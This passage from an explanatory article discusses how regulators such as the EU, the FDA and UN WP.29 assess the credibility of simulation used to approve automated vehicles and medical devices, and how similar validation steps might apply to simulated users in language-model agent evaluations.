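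The regulation leaves the manufacturer to set a numerical threshold for agreement between simulation and reality, and to justify why the remaining difference is acceptable for the purpose of the test. It is much more specific elsewhere, requiring, for example, a test with a pedestrian dummy crossing at 5 km/h and another with a cyclist dummy crossing at 15 km/h.

The manufacturer also has to add safety margins that reflect the simulator's uncertainty. In the braking example, a manufacturer that knew about the 5% error could require the simulated car to stop at least 1 m short of the pedestrian. The run with the pedestrian at 27 m would then correctly fail in simulation. But this works only if the manufacturer has measured the real car's braking.

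### More evidence for riskier decisions

Under the EU regulation, how much assessment a model in a toolchain needs depends on how badly people could be hurt if the model is wrong and how much the simulated results influence the driving system. Some models need a full assessment, some need none, and the assessor decides about the rest.

The US Food and Drug Administration uses similar factors in its 2023 guidance on computational models in applications to market medical devices. It considers how much the model influences a decision relative to other evidence, and how serious a wrong decision would be. It recommends that companies supply more evidence of the model's credibility as this combined risk grows.

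Suppose a company simulates the stresses in an artificial heart valve. If it uses the simulation only to choose which of ten sizes to test in a laboratory, those tests provide a further check. If the simulation replaces the tests, an error could lead to a fracture inside a patient, so the company needs much better evidence that the model predicts real fractures. The guidance sets no general threshold of agreement either. It covers models based on physics or other known mechanisms, not stand-alone machine-learning models.

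### The UN rules adopted in 2026

WP.29, the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle regulations, started with guidelines on safety requirements and test methods for automated driving. Siemens, which sells simulation software, warns in a summary that models represent reality only coarsely, so manufacturers must carefully assess whether a model can replace real tests. *ADS* (2024), an entry on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, records a July 2024 proposal to turn the guidelines into provisions for new UN rules.

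WP.29 adopted those rules in June 2026, in two versions. UN Regulation 185 takes effect in January 2027, according to Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*. The other version is a Global Technical Regulation, which twelve members, including China, the EU and the United States, voted for and three abstained on, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). It does not automatically become national law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of it.

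UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must ensure their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria. A late amendment to the Global Technical Regulation, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, requires manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations.

Regulation 185 also treats simulation as one of three sources of evidence, alongside track tests and tests on real roads. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring test coverage, quotes a paragraph under which assessors check whether the three together cover enough situations to support the manufacturer's *safety case*, its structured argument that the vehicle is safe. A manufacturer whose simulator has no snow could fill the gap with winter track tests. The manufacturer must state its own coverage metrics and targets. However, coverage only measures which situations were tested, so simulated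 tests can cover every kind of wet road even if the simulator gives the car too much grip on all of them.

Like the EU regulation, the UN rules depend heavily on the manufacturer's argument. Japan's representative told WP.29 in March that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass-or-fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The law firm Sidley's briefing *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) similarly contrasts the draft's "safety assurance" approach with explicit performance metrics.

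Standards bodies offer more detailed guidance. An ISO document gives guidelines for qualifying virtual test environments for automated driving, in open-loop and closed-loop tests. It does not cover validating individual models, such as a simulated sensor, so manufacturers need another method for those. *A Comprehensive Approach for the Validation of Virtual Testing Toolchains* (2021), from the industry alliance IAMTS, sets out four steps for validating simulated tests against physical ones.

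### Learned simulators and language-model agents

These procedures were easier to design for simulators that engineers built from equations. An engineer can measure a real tyre and compare it with the tyre model, but a world model that generates video has no separate tyre model to check. Oefinger and colleagues report that every existing accreditation procedure assumes a conventional, physics-based simulator. The most recent standards document they cite mentions world models as an emerging technology but gives no criteria for accepting their test results, so they proposed their own five levels of evidence.

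General standards for testing AI also contain few binding requirements for simulation. ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, a 2020 technical report on testing AI-based systems, discusses virtual test environments, but technical reports only give guidance.

For language-model agents, the closest equivalent may be the EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories commit to evaluations of their most capable models that have "external validity", meaning that the results can serve as a guide to behaviour outside the test environment. The code sets no minimum level of agreement between simulated and real behaviour, and no authority accredits a particular simulated customer or office for a particular use.

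A developer could still apply the same three steps to a simulated airline customer. Verification would check whether the customer follows its instructions, and validation would check whether agents succeed as often with it as with people. Finally, the developer would decide which uses the simulated customer is accurate enough for. If the success rates measured with it are typically wrong by 12 percentage points, it might be acceptable for choosing between two agents whose scores are 40 points apart, but not between two that are 3 points apart.

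### Whether a sound process makes accurate predictions

A manufacturer could follow the EU rules and still have a simulator that predicts real failures badly. The manufacturer chooses the measurements, validation scenarios and tolerance, and the authority may do no more than review the documents. The regulation suggests comparing measurements such as positions, speeds, detection rates and when braking starts. It does not require manufacturers to report how often simulated and real tests give the same verdict, which even researchers rarely publish.

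Whether a simulator looks accurate can depend on what is measured. A simulation handbook that compared only steering angles would have made the Donkey Car simulator look accurate, even though the physical car failed many of the tests that the simulated car passed.

According to the description of prostep ivip's industry project *Handling of AI-based Virtual Systems for Homologation of AD/ADAS*, the EU regulation is not specific enough for companies to put approval into practice. Steimle and colleagues reported in 2021 that experts still commonly validated simulations by comparing graphs of simulated and measured data by eye. They warned that this subjective method usually gives no objective evidence that the results are good enough for a safety decision.

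A universal threshold would not solve the problem, though. The 5% braking error makes no difference when the pedestrian is 30 m away, but it changes the verdict at 27 m. If regulators required 95% agreement between verdicts, a manufacturer could reach it by choosing mostly routine scenarios. Manufacturers can reasonably set the tolerance themselves, as long as someone independent checks their reasons.

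Under the UN rules, assessors do some of this checking through *confirmatory tests* of the manufacturer's own results. Officials and industry were still working on guidance for these tests in 2026. SAE, an engineering association, proposed that the tests should verify the accuracy of the manufacturer's testing, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. Other proposed wording, reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, would let assessors ask for variations in starting conditions or parameters to see whether the manufacturer's evidence is representative.

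The European Commission proposed that confirmatory tests could be virtual, within the toolchain's capability, according to GlobalAutoRegs. These tests could expose a manufacturer that had reported only its best scenarios. But if the assessor uses the manufacturer's simulator, the tests will repeat any error in how it models the brakes.

Monitoring after approval comes closer to testing the prediction. The European Commission requires manufacturers to report every year how their vehicles perform in service, and to show that this is consistent with their assessment before the vehicles went on the market. They must report serious collisions without delay.

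Monitoring should reveal common problems, but rare ones may take years to appear. Most fully automated vehicles in the EU still come under a small-series scheme that allows at most 1,500 registrations per type each year. If 1,500 vehicles each drove 50,000 km in a year, they would cover 75 million km, short of the hundreds of millions needed to compare their death rate with that of human drivers. Monitoring also finds an error only after the public has been exposed to it. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the motoring organisation FIA, calls the UN rules the beginning of an evolving framework and not the definitive validation of the technology.

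Regulators could ask manufacturers to compare simulated and real test verdicts without setting a required level of agreement. EU approval already involves staged tests with dummy pedestrians, cyclists and cars, so a manufacturer could simulate each test beforehand and report both verdicts. The vehicle would probably pass most tests both in simulation and in reality, which would provide little evidence of whether the simulator can reproduce a failure. Tests in which another vehicle cuts into the lane would be more informative, because the regulation requires them to include cases where a collision is unavoidable.
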